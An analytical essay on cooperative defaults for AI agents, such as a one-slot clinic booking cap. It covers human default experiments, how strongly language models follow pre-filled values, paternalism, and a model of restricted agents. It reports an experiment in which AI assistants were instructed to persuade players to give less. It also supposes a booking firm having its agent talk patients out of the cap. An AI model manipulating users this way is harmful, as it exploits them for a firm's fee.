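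Montero-Porras and colleagues tested both a cooperative and a selfish default on a shared resource, in groups of four over ten rounds. In each round, every player took between 1 and 30 tokens. A player who took x tokens earned

x × (2.3 − 0.025X)

where X was the total the group took. If all four took 11, close to the best level for the group, each earned 13.2. If all four took 23, X reached 92 and everyone earned nothing. Purely self-interested players would settle at about 18 each and earn 9.

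For the first five rounds, 156 players saw a pre-filled value of 11, another 156 saw 23, and 100 had to enter a number themselves. In the last five rounds, everyone had to enter a number. The table shows the average number of tokens each player took. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts give the figures for the first round in their later study.

| Rounds | Default of 11 | No default | Default of 23 |
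|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 12.9 | 14.4 | 19.8 |
| Rounds 1 to 5 | 15.1 | 15.9 | 18.8 |
| Rounds 6 to 10, with the default removed | 16.3 | 16.7 | 16.9 |

The cooperative default reduced extraction at first, but by the fourth round its effect was no longer significant, even though the default number, 11, was still on the screen. The selfish default raised extraction the whole time it was shown. Once the defaults disappeared, the three groups behaved alike. Cappelletti and colleagues also found that players chose the default contribution less often after its removal. But Fosgaard and Piovesan found that players who had seen the free-rider default cooperated less in a later game that had no default, so the evidence on whether defaults create lasting habits is mixed.

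The selfish default moved players more than the cooperative one, partly because it was further from what they took without a default. That was about 14 tokens in the first round, only 3 away from the cooperative default of 11 but almost 9 away from the selfish default of 23. Relative to those distances, the gap between the two effects is smaller but still there, with players moving 44% of the way to the cooperative default and 63% of the way to the selfish one.

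The imbalance was greater in money, because each additional token does more damage as the total rises. If every group had taken the average for its condition over the first five rounds, it would have earned about 45 units per round without a default, 48 with the cooperative default and 32 with the selfish one. On these figures, a company does more harm by shipping a selfish default than good by shipping a cooperative one.

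The defaults influenced even people who were inclined to do the opposite. Players who had scored as cooperative on an earlier test took more than usual when the default was 23, and players who had scored as selfish took less in the early rounds when it was 11. This weakens the idea that a user-first default simply leaves the decision to each user. At a clinic, such a default could lead patients who would gladly have kept to one slot to hold two.

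In each of the first five rounds, these players saw a pre-filled number, confirmed or changed it, and then learned how much the rest of their group had taken. The user of an agent may go months without seeing the setting, so the quick decay in the game probably overstates how soon a patient would abandon the cap. It may be a better guide to what happens after she learns that other people's agents are holding two.

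### When a firm wants users to leave the default

Pension providers have little reason to fight automatic enrolment. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, studied a default that banks had good reason to fight, because they earn money from the fees it restricts. In the United States, a bank may not charge a fee for covering certain overdrafts unless the customer has agreed to the service, so customers do not have it by default.

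Willis calls such a default slippery because the firm can undermine each of the causes that normally keep people in it. On the blog Credit Slips (2013), she explains that banks made it more burdensome for customers to keep the default than to leave it, so the effort that usually keeps people in a default instead pushed them out. She adds that those who opt out may be the people who would have benefited most from staying. She concludes that a default meant to protect people is unlikely to work against a firm that has the motive and means to move them out of it, unless regulators also restrict what the firm may do.

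A platform that chooses a cooperative default presumably wants it to last. Willis's warning applies when someone else has chosen the default, as when a model developer builds in the one-slot cap and a booking firm that earns a fee per reservation sells the finished product. The firm could ask at every booking whether the patient would like a better chance of being seen, and permanently remove the cap the first time the patient says yes. Patients who book most often would see the question most often, so the cap could stop applying to the users who place the most holds.

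Users can also opt out of a default by mistake, without anyone pushing them. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue in *Rethinking Nudge* (2021) that people may opt out uninformed when a default is hard to understand. A patient who finds a switch labelled "limit my bookings" would reasonably turn it off.

Unlike a bank's form, an agent can persuade people through conversation. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested how well this works with 1,283 people, most of them in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received ten tokens and decided how many to give to prevent a flood. The group needed to give an average of six per player. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost the tokens they had kept.

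Players in most conditions first made a provisional pledge. Some then read a fixed message in favour of giving more. Others chatted for at least 30 seconds with an AI assistant instructed to get them to give either more or less, and then made their final decision. In the personalised versions, the assistant adapted its arguments to whether a player had scored as cooperative or individualistic on a test.

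| Condition | Rounds in which the group succeeded, out of 5 | Average tokens given | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative assistant | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative assistant, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish assistant | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish assistant, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

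The cooperative assistants raised the number of successful rounds per game by about half a round, and the selfish ones lowered it by between 1.2 and 1.7. The cooperative effect appeared mainly in the first round and then faded, even though the conversations continued. The selfish effect remained significant throughout. Players who followed selfish advice also earned smaller bonuses, because everyone in the group was getting the same advice.

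Møller and colleagues take this as a sign that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that. The selfish assistant pushed harder, usually suggesting that players give two or three tokens less, while the cooperative one suggested giving one more. Players without an assistant were also already giving slightly more than the group needed. Once a group has met its target, another token only costs the giver money, so persuading players to give more could help much less than persuading them to give less could hurt.

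The assistants also only made arguments and left the decisions to the players. The result is relevant to defaults because a booking firm that wanted the cap removed could have its agent make a similar argument to each patient, in a friendly tone, just before she confirms.

### How strongly models follow a pre-filled value

The platform may write a default into the agent's standing instructions, or a web page the agent uses, such as a clinic's booking page, may already have a default value filled in. In the second case, the clinic or whoever built the page has some influence over what another company's agent does.

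Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts measured this influence in seven models, four of them from OpenAI. The models played one round of each of two games. One was the extraction game described above, with choices from 0 to 30. In the other, four players each contributed between 0 and 30 units, and each lost 90% of their money if the total fell below 60.

The measure they use is net pull:

net pull = (probability of the pre-filled value when it is shown) − (probability of the same value with no default)

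If a model picks 18 with a probability of 0.3 when nothing is filled in and 0.9 when 18 is filled in, the net pull is 0.6. A net pull of 0 means the default didn't change the model's probability of choosing that number. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts read the probabilities directly from each model's output instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

They presented each default in one of four ways, which differed by a single sentence.

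| Wording | Net pull, extraction game | Net pull, contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Value is pre-selected, and you can change it | 0.529 | 0.412 |
| Value is pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.703 | 0.433 |
| Value is shown by default, and you should select whatever you prefer | 0.415 | 0.149 |
| The system suggests the value | 0.699 | 0.321 |

Defaults had the weakest effect in both games under the permissive wording, which invites the model to select whatever it prefers. This wording weakened cooperative and harmful defaults alike. A developer who writes "hold one slot by default, but do whatever seems best" may therefore lose much of the default's effect by adding the second clause. The other wordings had less predictable results. Compared with the neutral first version, calling the value a suggestion from the system strengthened the default's effect in the extraction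 game and weakened it in the contribution game.

Wording could greatly change how often a model kept the pre-filled value. When that value was 26, a greedy choice that no strategy in the game calls for, Qwen3.5-9B chose it with probability 0.27 under the neutral wording, 0.90 under both stronger wordings and 0.00 under the permissive one. GPT-5.1 chose it at least 92% of the time under every wording, and Llama 3.3 almost never chose it.

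Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts's figures don't clearly support their conclusion that wording matters more than which model is playing. Averaged over the four wordings, net pull in the extraction game ran from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini, a wider gap than the one between the strongest and weakest wordings. In the contribution game, Gemma did not respond to the default under any wording. A model's response could also differ between games. Under the neutral wording, GPT-5.4 had a net pull of 0.63 in the extraction game and 0.04 in the contribution game. A company therefore can't test one model with one sentence and assume that the result will hold for its product.

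Models responded more than people to the cooperative default. A pre-filled value of 11 lowered the models' average extraction by 5.5 tokens, compared with 1.5 for the human players in their first round. A value of 23 raised it by 3.3 tokens, compared with 5.4 for people. If real agents responded the same way, a restrained setting would influence the agent more reliably than it influences the person the agent works for.

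The effect was weaker when the models had only three options, 0, 15 and 30, instead of 31. One explanation is that there is little reason to prefer 17 to 18, so a hint can easily change which one a model picks, while there are clearer reasons to choose or reject each of three widely spaced options. The clinic agent's choice between one slot and two is closer to the three-option case.

Other research has also found that models respond to defaults, sometimes more than people do. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts attribute this finding to *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (June 2026), by Cherep, Maes and Singh. An earlier version, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), gives figures for a game in which players chose among prizes. Making an option the default raised the probability that people chose it from 0.51 to 0.88. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability rose from 0.33 to 0.99.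 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro reacted less strongly. These models are several generations old, so the figures are better evidence that models vary than that today's agents are unusually easy to steer.

The newer experiment also has gaps. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts could include only models whose output probabilities were available, which excluded Claude and Gemini. They turned off step-by-step reasoning in the OpenAI models and told every model to answer without explanation. Deployed agents often reason at length before they act, and if models resemble the people in *The Limits of Defaults*, that reasoning could considerably weaken the default's effect. The models also had no user to act for and chose what they "most prefer", whereas a booking agent has a patient's request to weigh against the default.

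### What nobody has counted

None of these researchers counted how many users of a real agent changed a setting that affects other people. Pension savers and game players are a poor substitute because they knew they were making a choice, while a patient may never learn that her agent could have held a second appointment slot.

A platform could measure this fairly easily by turning the cap on by default for half of its new users and off for the other half, then comparing how many extra holds the two groups' agents place after a month and after a year. It could require a third group to choose a setting before their first booking. Counting holds would capture more than counting changes on the settings page, because it would include patients who lift the cap in a passing message and cases where the model ignores it.

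The company would also need to distinguish deliberate changes from accidental ones. If context can override the cap, a patient who mentions her pain may switch it off without knowing it was on. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts tested only one decision at a time, so it is unclear from their results whether an agent still applies a cap after a long conversation with an increasingly anxious user.

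Even an accurate opt-out rate would be hard to interpret without knowing who opted out. If one patient in ten lifts the cap, and these are mostly shift workers who value a spare slot at 5, each hold leaves the group better off by 2. If they are patients who value a spare slot at 2 and agreed because a booking firm asked at the right moment, each hold leaves the group worse off by 1.

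## Whether a default that benefits other people is paternalistic

Some patients at the clinic will keep the one-slot cap without ever having thought about it, so the company has decided for them. Critics of defaults often call this paternalism. That term fits automatic enrolment in a pension plan fairly well, because the plan is meant to benefit the person enrolled. The cap is meant to benefit other patients, so the term fits it badly, and anyone who objects to the cap needs a different argument.

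The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* defines a person or organisation as acting paternalistically towards someone if they interfere with her liberty or autonomy, do so without her consent, and do so only because they believe it will do her good. A company would meet all three conditions if its agent refused to cancel a user's cancer screening on the grounds that she would regret cancelling.

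The cap does not meet the last condition, because the company leaves the spare slot free to benefit the other patients. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudges, use "paternalism" more loosely, for any nudge meant to make the nudged person better off. Even their usage excludes nudges meant to help someone else. The encyclopedia's example of such a nudge is a picture of starving infants that moves people to give to Oxfam.

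A company that supplies all four agents might reply that the cap is for each patient's own good, since she ends at 0 instead of −1. But the arrangement is more like a mutual agreement than paternalism, because her gain comes from the other three caps. Her own cap makes her 2 worse off, so she would benefit if she alone could lift it.

Philosophers distinguish several kinds of paternalism. The definitions below follow the encyclopedia, with examples adapted to agents.

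| Kinds | Difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft and hard | A soft paternalist interferes only to check that a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. A hard paternalist may stop her even if she is. | Asking whether the user really meant to cancel her screening; refusing to cancel it |
| Weak and strong | A weak paternalist corrects the means a person picks for her own ends. A strong one may override the ends. | Switching a user who wants the earliest slot to a faster clinic; booking check-ups for a user who doesn't care about her health |
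| Narrow and broad | The narrow sense covers only coercion by the state. The broad sense includes institutions and individuals. | A law against cancelling screenings; a company's refusal to cancel them |
| Pure and impure | Pure paternalism restricts only the people it protects. Impure paternalism restricts others too. | Limiting a user's own gambling; refusing to help a user sell cigarettes to willing adults |
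| Welfare and moral | One aims at a person's health, wealth or happiness, the other at her character. | Blocking a ruinous purchase; making a user share so that she becomes a better person |

A cooperative default could more easily become moral paternalism than any other kind. If a company shipped the cap to make its customers more considerate, it would be acting for their own moral good, and that would be paternalistic. Whether the cap is paternalistic therefore depends on why the company chose it.

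### Preventing harm and making people generous

John Stuart Mill made the best-known case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may exercise power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, and his own good is not a sufficient reason. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments behind Mill's position: that leaving people alone has good consequences, and that free choice is valuable in itself. He thinks the first can establish only a presumption against interference, while the second supports something closer to a ban. These arguments protect a patient's choices about her own life, but they don't give her a claim to a slot that other patients need.

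The spare hold is less clearly a harm than the arithmetic suggests. Mill also observed that when two people compete for something, the winner gains from the other's loss, and that society rightly tolerates this. A patient who books the last Tuesday appointment makes somebody else wait until Wednesday, but hardly anyone would say that she should have left it. A second hold looks worse because she will probably not use the slot. Even so, whether it is a harm depends on what each patient has a right to. A second hold takes somebody else's slot if the clinic allows one per patient, but not if slots go to whoever asks first, in which case leaving one free is a kindness.

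The harm principle can also give a different result from a calculation of total benefit. A spare slot harms the other patients by 3 whether it is worth 4 to a shift worker or 2 to someone else, but it lowers total benefit only in the second case. On Mill's view, harm to others makes an act a candidate for restriction, and somebody still has to weigh that harm against the harm the restriction would do.

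A charitable donation is a clearer case. Suppose a shopping agent adds $1 for a children's charity to every order unless its user objects. A user who declines leaves the charity no worse off, so the default makes her generous but prevents no harm. Mill accepted that society could compel some acts that benefit others, such as giving evidence in court or saving a life, but giving a dollar to a charity that the company picked is very different from those. A carbon offset added to a flight falls somewhere in between, because it addresses damage that the flight does.

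None of this rules out the donation default. Mill was writing about compulsion, and a setting that the user can switch off needs less justification than a law. But the company can't defend the donation by saying it prevents harm, as it might defend the cap, so it needs another argument.

### Spending the user's money and time

The simplest objection to a cooperative default is that the company gives away something that belongs to the user. The patient loses a spare slot worth 2. The shopper loses a dollar per order, so someone who places five orders a week would donate $260 a year without having decided to.

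The usual reply, from Thaler and Sunstein's general defence of nudges, is that some default is unavoidable and a nudge leaves every option open. This reply has some force at the clinic, where an agent that takes spare slots by default imposes a total loss of 3 on three people who haven't consented either and can't opt out of someone else's agent.

The argument that some default is unavoidable is very weak at the checkout, because the agent can charge the shopper only for what she ordered, a setting that spends nobody's money without permission. The company must choose some default, but that does not show that every choice is equally defensible.

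The opt-out is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a user who has never heard of the cap has not agreed to it by leaving it on. *Nudge and Democracy* (2011), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that the state makes people save for old age because it prefers not to let them die on street corners, and that it offers an opt-out it knows few will take for political cover. A company could likewise offer a switch on its settings page more to answer critics than to serve users.

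### Steering people through inattention

A default works partly because people don't get round to changing it, and some philosophers object to any influence of this kind. Hausman and Welch (2010, quoted in Gingerich 2015) warn that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing". To the extent that nudges undermine a person's control over her own deliberation, they consider nudges to be, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as open coercion. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, uses their work to explain why people feel uneasy about nudges that leave all their options open, which may reduce their autonomy even though they remain free to choose.

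Defenders can fairly reply that a user-first default benefits from inattention just as much. Setting the default by accident would not make users more autonomous either. The encyclopedia discusses whether students choose more autonomously when a cafeteria manager arranges the food at random than when she deliberately arranges it in exactly the same way, and it is hard to see why they would. Sunstein adds, in *The Ethics of Nudging*, that some nudges promote autonomy by letting people spend their limited time and attention on what matters most to them. People delegate to agents for much the same reason, and a patient who had to deliberate about every appointment hold would gain little from using an agent instead of phoning the clinic.

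But this defence was meant for nudges that help the person nudged. When an employer exploits a pension saver's inattention, the saver at least gets the pension, whereas the patient's inattention benefits three strangers. The company avoids the charge of paternalism because its default helps other people, but for the same reason it can't say that it acted for the patient's own good. The objection from inertia is therefore more serious for a cooperative default than for a pension plan, unless the patient shares the default's aim.

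The encyclopedia gives a test that could separate the two cases. A nudge limits a person's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she knew about it, and the nudge would then stop working. A patient who learns about the cap and doesn't mind it has lost little, but one who immediately lifts it has been making choices she would not have made knowingly. How many patients belong to each group is an empirical question that philosophy can't answer.

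### Guessing what the user would want on reflection

A company might say that most patients would approve of the cap if they thought about it. Thaler and Sunstein rely on a similar idea when they try to steer people towards the choices those people would make without errors of judgement. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this "purified" preference may not exist, since behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of the alternatives. A patient might approve of the cap when she fails to get an appointment and resent it when her shift changes.

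The best reply is that if the cap exists to protect other patients, the company doesn't need to guess whether this patient secretly wants it, just as a town can set a speed limit without working out what each driver really wants. Davidson and MacAskill's appeal to what users would collectively choose also shifts the question from one user's preferences to a rule for everyone.

The reply doesn't justify the donation, because the company has no harm to point to, only its guess that the shopper would like to give, and to this charity. Nor can a company use the reply if it has described its default as a guess about the user. OpenAI does this in its rulebook, where it assumes that the user has a weak preference for the general flourishing of humanity. The assumption may well be true of most people, but "weak" is too vague to settle whether a particular patient would give up 2 to save strangers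 3.

### Who may decide what is fair

Even people who want considerate agents may not want a software company to decide what counts as considerate. One slot per patient is not a neutral rule, because it treats a nurse on rotating shifts like someone who is free every afternoon. The clinic could instead give priority to urgent cases, or let patients take slots in the order they ask. Each rule is fair on some view of fairness, and the booking firm has no public mandate to choose among them.

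The firm can answer that a user-first default also favors some people, because it amounts to first come, first served and gives an advantage to whoever has the fastest agent. People can at least debate a published cap. Davidson and MacAskill would also limit cooperative defaults to uncontroversial matters.

Agreement on the goal seems to matter a great deal. The encyclopedia describes experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum (2015) in which respondents on the left mostly supported nudges illustrated with a liberal agenda and opposed the same nudges when the illustration was conservative. Respondents on the right did the reverse. If agents behave the same way in a field where users disagree about fairness, many of those users will probably regard behavior the company considers decent as manipulation.

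The firm's answer fails where someone with a better claim to decide could do so. The clinic knows its patients' needs and is responsible for its own queue, so a firm that imposes a cap without asking substitutes its judgement for the clinic's. At the checkout, the shopper can pick a charity herself. A firm's own rule is easiest to justify for resources that nobody runs, such as a quiet back road.

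An organisation's motive also affects its standing to nudge people. In seven experiments, Alempaki, Isoni and Read (2023, *Tainted nudge*) found that people rated a beneficial nudge less favourably if the organisation behind it made a profit. The nudges in their scenarios benefited the customers being nudged, for example through healthier eating, so the results may not apply to a default that benefits strangers.

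### What the public accepts

Surveys in Sweden and the United States have found that people generally accept nudges, although many also consider them an intrusion on freedom of choice. People accept "pro-social" nudges, which benefit society, less readily than "pro-self" ones, which benefit the person nudged. Later Swedish surveys found the same gap when comparing defaults for organ donation and carbon offsets with defaults for retirement saving and cancer screening. The gap was modest, and both kinds were rated favourably on average. The cases also differ in more than who benefits, since donating an organ is much more to ask of someone than attending a screening.

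*Do Europeans like nudges?* reports broad support in six countries for 12 of 15 nudges and broad opposition to the other three. This pattern suggests that people overwhelmingly favour a nudge if they think it has legitimate goals and fits the interests or values of most people. A cap that keeps appointments available could meet both conditions, although the survey asked about policies in general and did not include such a cap.

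The public prefers defaults to outright restrictions but likes them least among nudges, according to Lemken, Wahnschafft and Eggers (2023) in *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*. In *Who accepts nudges?*, a default did not win majority support, and participants rated it the most intrusive and least effective of three nudges.

Lemken and colleagues tested a case very close to the checkout donation, in which shoppers had to object if they did not want to pay for a donation sticker on regional milk products. According to FoodNavigator's *Big Brother is nudging you* (2024), asking shoppers whether they wanted to donate, instead of assuming they did, did not make the idea more acceptable. If people had mainly objected to the default's reliance on inertia, the question should have helped. Perhaps they disliked the cause, or any request for money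 while shopping. By contrast, support for a pre-filled shopping basket rose when it was labelled "climate-friendly", so an openly stated social purpose doesn't necessarily put people off.

### What people choose when they program an agent

People's opinions about nudges are only indirect evidence of what they want from their own agents. Several research groups have gathered more direct evidence by having people set up software to decide for them in a social dilemma.

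De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people cooperated more when programming self-driving vehicles than when driving themselves. The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the dilemma without cars. They attribute it to people setting the rule in advance, which makes them less aware of the small selfish gain available at each moment and gives the wider goal more weight. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), the experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, and the result surprised Gratch, who had expected people to become more selfish when a machine represented them.

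*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used the game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models, with the risk fixed at 90%. Some participants picked one of five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters. Others configured an agent by setting its first payment and its response when the rest of the group paid more or less than a chosen amount. Nobody could change an agent after the game began.

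Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran a larger version online with 460 people in groups of four (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, 2025). The target was 80 and the risk 50%, so paying a fair share and paying nothing had the same expected value. After the first game, participants unexpectedly got a chance to reprogram their agents and play again. The table shows how many groups reached the target.

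| Experiment | People playing for themselves | People playing through agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | 8 of 12 (67%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Terrucha and colleagues, first game | 37 of 44 (84%) | 42 of 71 (59%) |

The results point in opposite directions. The earlier experiment was small, and the difference it found was four failed groups against three, which could easily be chance. Its human players also came from a previous study. In the later experiment, groups with agents contributed more than groups without when each player could choose among three amounts per round, and there was no significant difference with five amounts. Many groups with agents still narrowly missed the target, because nobody could correct a small error in an agent's rule during the game. People can want a cooperative result and still fail to program it, which is an argument for letting a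 company do some of the programming.

The agents they programmed only partly resemble the clinic's cap. Of the 48 people who configured an agent in the earlier experiment, 31% had it pay the equal share in every round, 41% had it pay mainly to make up for others' shortfalls, and 10% had it reward others' contributions with its own. Only 8% had it pay nothing. At the clinic, an agent that makes up shortfalls would hold back when the queue was in trouble and take a spare slot when everyone else was being considerate. In the later experiment, only 16 of 284 people gave their agents a fixed rule. This probably overstates how much people wanted conditional rules, since participants had many separate settings to fill in and an agent counted as fixed only if all of them matched. Still, most of these participants did not choose a rule that, like the cap, takes no account of other people's agents.

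The newest results give less support to the idea that delegation makes people cooperate. Terrucha and Nils Köbis have planned a study of 3,200 participants across four games, and Terrucha presented first results in 2026. Participants either decided for themselves, had to delegate to an AI, or could choose whether to delegate. Those who delegated kept full control by writing the agent's rules, setting its goals, selecting its training data or writing its prompt, depending on the kind of agent. RC Trust (2026), Terrucha's research centre, reports that delegation increased generosity in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much to give another, but reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the Snowdrift Game. In the Snowdrift Game, each player wants a shared job done but would prefer the other to do it.

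The centre's summary gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unknown. If they hold up, they pose a problem for the clinic, because holding a spare slot resembles the prisoner's dilemma much more than giving money away. Participants were also more likely to delegate again when delegation had earned them more than playing for themselves. A company whose capped agent leaves customers worse off could therefore lose them even if they did not object to the cap in principle.

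Bargaining experiments give further reason for doubt. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite three studies of negotiation or trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are when dealing with each other directly.

### Why a choice in the laboratory is not consent to a factory setting

Participants in these experiments chose what their agents would do, but the user of an agent with a factory setting may not know that there was a choice. This difference is especially important because choosing in advance seems to have produced much of the cooperation. In another experiment by de Melo and colleagues, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe, people acted just as fairly when they had no machine to program and wrote down beforehand what they would do in each situation. A default removes this advance decision, so the findings are better evidence for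 asking users to choose during set-up than for choosing on their behalf.

The agents in the collective-risk games also bound their owners until the game ended. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, treats delegation as a form of commitment that keeps people from changing course in response to others. A patient who can lift the cap just by telling her agent to has made no such commitment. She may endorse the cap at first, then drop it when she hears that her neighbour's agent holds two slots.

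In the laboratory, everyone in the group programmed an agent under the same rules, so a person who set her own agent to cooperate knew that the others faced the same decision. A company's customer may be the only capped patient in the queue. People also want different things from their own machines than from other people's. De Melo points to research in which people preferred that other people's self-driving cars save as many lives as possible, even at the driver's expense, but wanted their own to protect the driver. A survey that found strong support for considerate agents could be measuring what people want from other people's agents.

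Most participants in the 2022 experiment said they would rather make their own decisions if they played again, although more of those who had configured their agents were willing to delegate. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the participants were mainly university students aged 19 to 33, and that most said they chose their agent because they wanted to help the group succeed. Students playing a laboratory game about a shared target may find it easier to act on that wish than a patient in pain who needs to see a doctor.

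Even a perfect survey would show only what most users would choose. If nine patients in ten would have chosen the cap, the tenth has still lost a slot without agreeing to it. Under Mill's principle, the company can defend that loss if her second hold would have harmed the other patients, but it can't use the same defence for taking a dollar from a shopper who never wanted to give it.

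## What happens to cooperative users when others switch cooperation off

A patient who approves of the one-slot cap may still regret keeping it if other patients lift theirs and gain at her expense. People may then notice who is doing better and choose their next agent accordingly.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, November 2026) models this process for dealings between two people. Each person picks either a restricted agent, which can only cooperate, or an unrestricted one. Each sees the other's choice before either side acts.

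### A prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of people

The table shows what one side earns, using Ao and Wu's illustrative numbers.

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other side does, but two defectors earn 1 each when they could have had 3.

Selfish people in the model care only about these earnings. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3, for a total of 6, so they prefer it to the 5 they could get by defecting against a cooperator. They still prefer to defect against a defector. Everyone knows the proportion of each type, but not which type they are facing.

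Without restricted agents, a conditional cooperator doesn't know whether the other side will cooperate. If the other side cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 6q to her and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), so she cooperates only if q is at least one half. Selfish people never cooperate, so cooperation requires conditional cooperators to make up at least half the population. If they are only a third, everyone defects and earns 1.

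A conditional cooperator who meets a restricted agent knows that it will cooperate, so she cooperates too, even if her own agent is unrestricted. The person who adopted the restricted agent then earns 6 instead of 1, a gain of 5. When the adopter meets a selfish person, she earns 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, the first person to adopt the restricted agent gains on average when 5x is greater than 1 − x, or when x is above one sixth.

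Suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, 60% of them, or a fifth of all people, adopt the restricted agent. The rest hold off because a restricted agent makes no difference when it meets another one, where a conditional cooperator would have cooperated anyway. At 60%, the expected gain and loss from adopting are equal. Selfish people don't adopt it, because they would lose the chance to earn 5.

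The average earnings, leaving out the bonus, are:

- Users of the restricted agent earn 1.0. They get 3 from the third of people who are conditional cooperators and 0 from everyone else.
- Conditional cooperators with an unrestricted agent earn 1.4. They get 3 from the fifth of people who have a restricted agent and 1 from the rest.
- Selfish people earn 1.8. They get 5 from that same fifth and 1 from the rest.

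The restricted agent raises earnings for everyone except its own users, who still earn 1.0, as everyone did before. These users don't feel cheated, because both groups of conditional cooperators value their results at 2.0 once the bonus is included.

### Why adoption falls to zero

Ao and Wu then let the population change, with whichever kind of person earns more becoming more common. Earnings exclude the bonus because it is a feeling, not income. In the example, conditional cooperators earn 1.16 on average across both agents and selfish people earn 1.8, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. The table shows values calculated from the model's formulas at four points in this decline.

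| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them with a restricted agent | Earnings with a restricted agent | Earnings of other conditional cooperators | Earnings of selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 60% | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| One quarter | 40% | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| One fifth | 20% | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| One sixth | 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As conditional cooperators become rarer, a restricted agent meets fewer people who respond to it by cooperating and more who exploit it, so fewer people want one. When conditional cooperators fall to one sixth of the population, nobody wants one. Everyone then defects and earns 1, as they did before the agent existed, but the share of conditional cooperators has halved. It would have stayed at a third if nobody had offered the restricted agent.

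The earnings in the first row follow directly from the payoffs, but the decline down the table depends on the further assumption that people's moral preferences follow their income from such dealings. The model determines the direction of this change but not its speed. People's characters may take a generation to change, whereas a company replaces its agents within months. The same result could come faster if customers compare earnings. Participants in Terrucha's delegation experiments were more willing to delegate again when delegation had been profitable.

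### Hidden choices, leaky restrictions and the right to refuse

The restricted agent helps its user only when the other side can see it. Suppose each side sees the other's agent with probability ρ. In this example, when ρ is above one third, nobody adopts a restricted agent unless the share of conditional cooperators exceeds 1/(6ρ). At ρ = 1/2 that threshold is exactly one third, so nobody in the example would adopt one. Cooperation then never starts, but the share of conditional cooperators doesn't fall.

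A slightly unreliable restriction is more popular than a perfect one, and it erodes cooperative preferences further. Suppose that one time in five the restricted agent leaves its user free to defect, and the other side can't tell when this has happened. Others still trust the user because the agent is labelled as restricted, and the user occasionally avoids being exploited. Adoption then continues until conditional cooperators fall to one seventh of the population.

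A right to refuse can stop the erosion altogether. Suppose either side can walk away and receive something worth more than 0 but less than 3. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, adopts the restricted agent, turns away anyone without one, and earns 3. A selfish person who switched to an unrestricted agent would lose partners and earn less. However, equilibria that favour selfish people remain, and Ao and Wu's model doesn't determine which one a population would reach.

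Refusing to deal with an agent that has cooperation switched off works better in bargaining than in queues. Someone selling a bicycle can turn away a buyer's agent for this reason, but a patient on a waiting list has no say over which agents the other patients use.

### When people get the restricted agent without choosing it

Everyone in the model chooses an agent freely, so only people who value cooperation end up with the restricted one. A default also applies to people who have never looked at the setting, and some of them are selfish.

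Suppose a company ships the restricted agent to everyone in the example, and 60% of each kind of person keep it. Restricted agents then make up 60% of the population instead of 20%. Their users earn 2.2 on average, more than twice what they earned when adoption was voluntary. Conditional cooperators who opted out also earn 2.2, and selfish people who opted out earn 3.4.

Inertia therefore has two opposing effects. Because there are more cooperators to exploit, a selfish person now gains 1.2 by opting out, compared with 0.8 when only volunteers cooperated, so the temptation to change the setting would grow. But many selfish people are cooperating without having noticed, which shrinks the average gap between the two kinds of people from 0.64 to 0.48 and would put less pressure on preferences.

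A default also gives other people less assurance than a restriction, because users can switch it off. A conditional cooperator who can see an agent's brand but can't verify its setting has to estimate how many of the brand's users have kept the default. By the threshold above, she will cooperate only if she expects at least half of them to have kept it. The default's stickiness therefore affects both how many agents cooperate and whether other people trust the ones that do. Ao and Wu's leaky restriction comes closest to this case, but they assume that it fails equally often for both kinds of people, whereas selfish users would presumably switch off a default more often.

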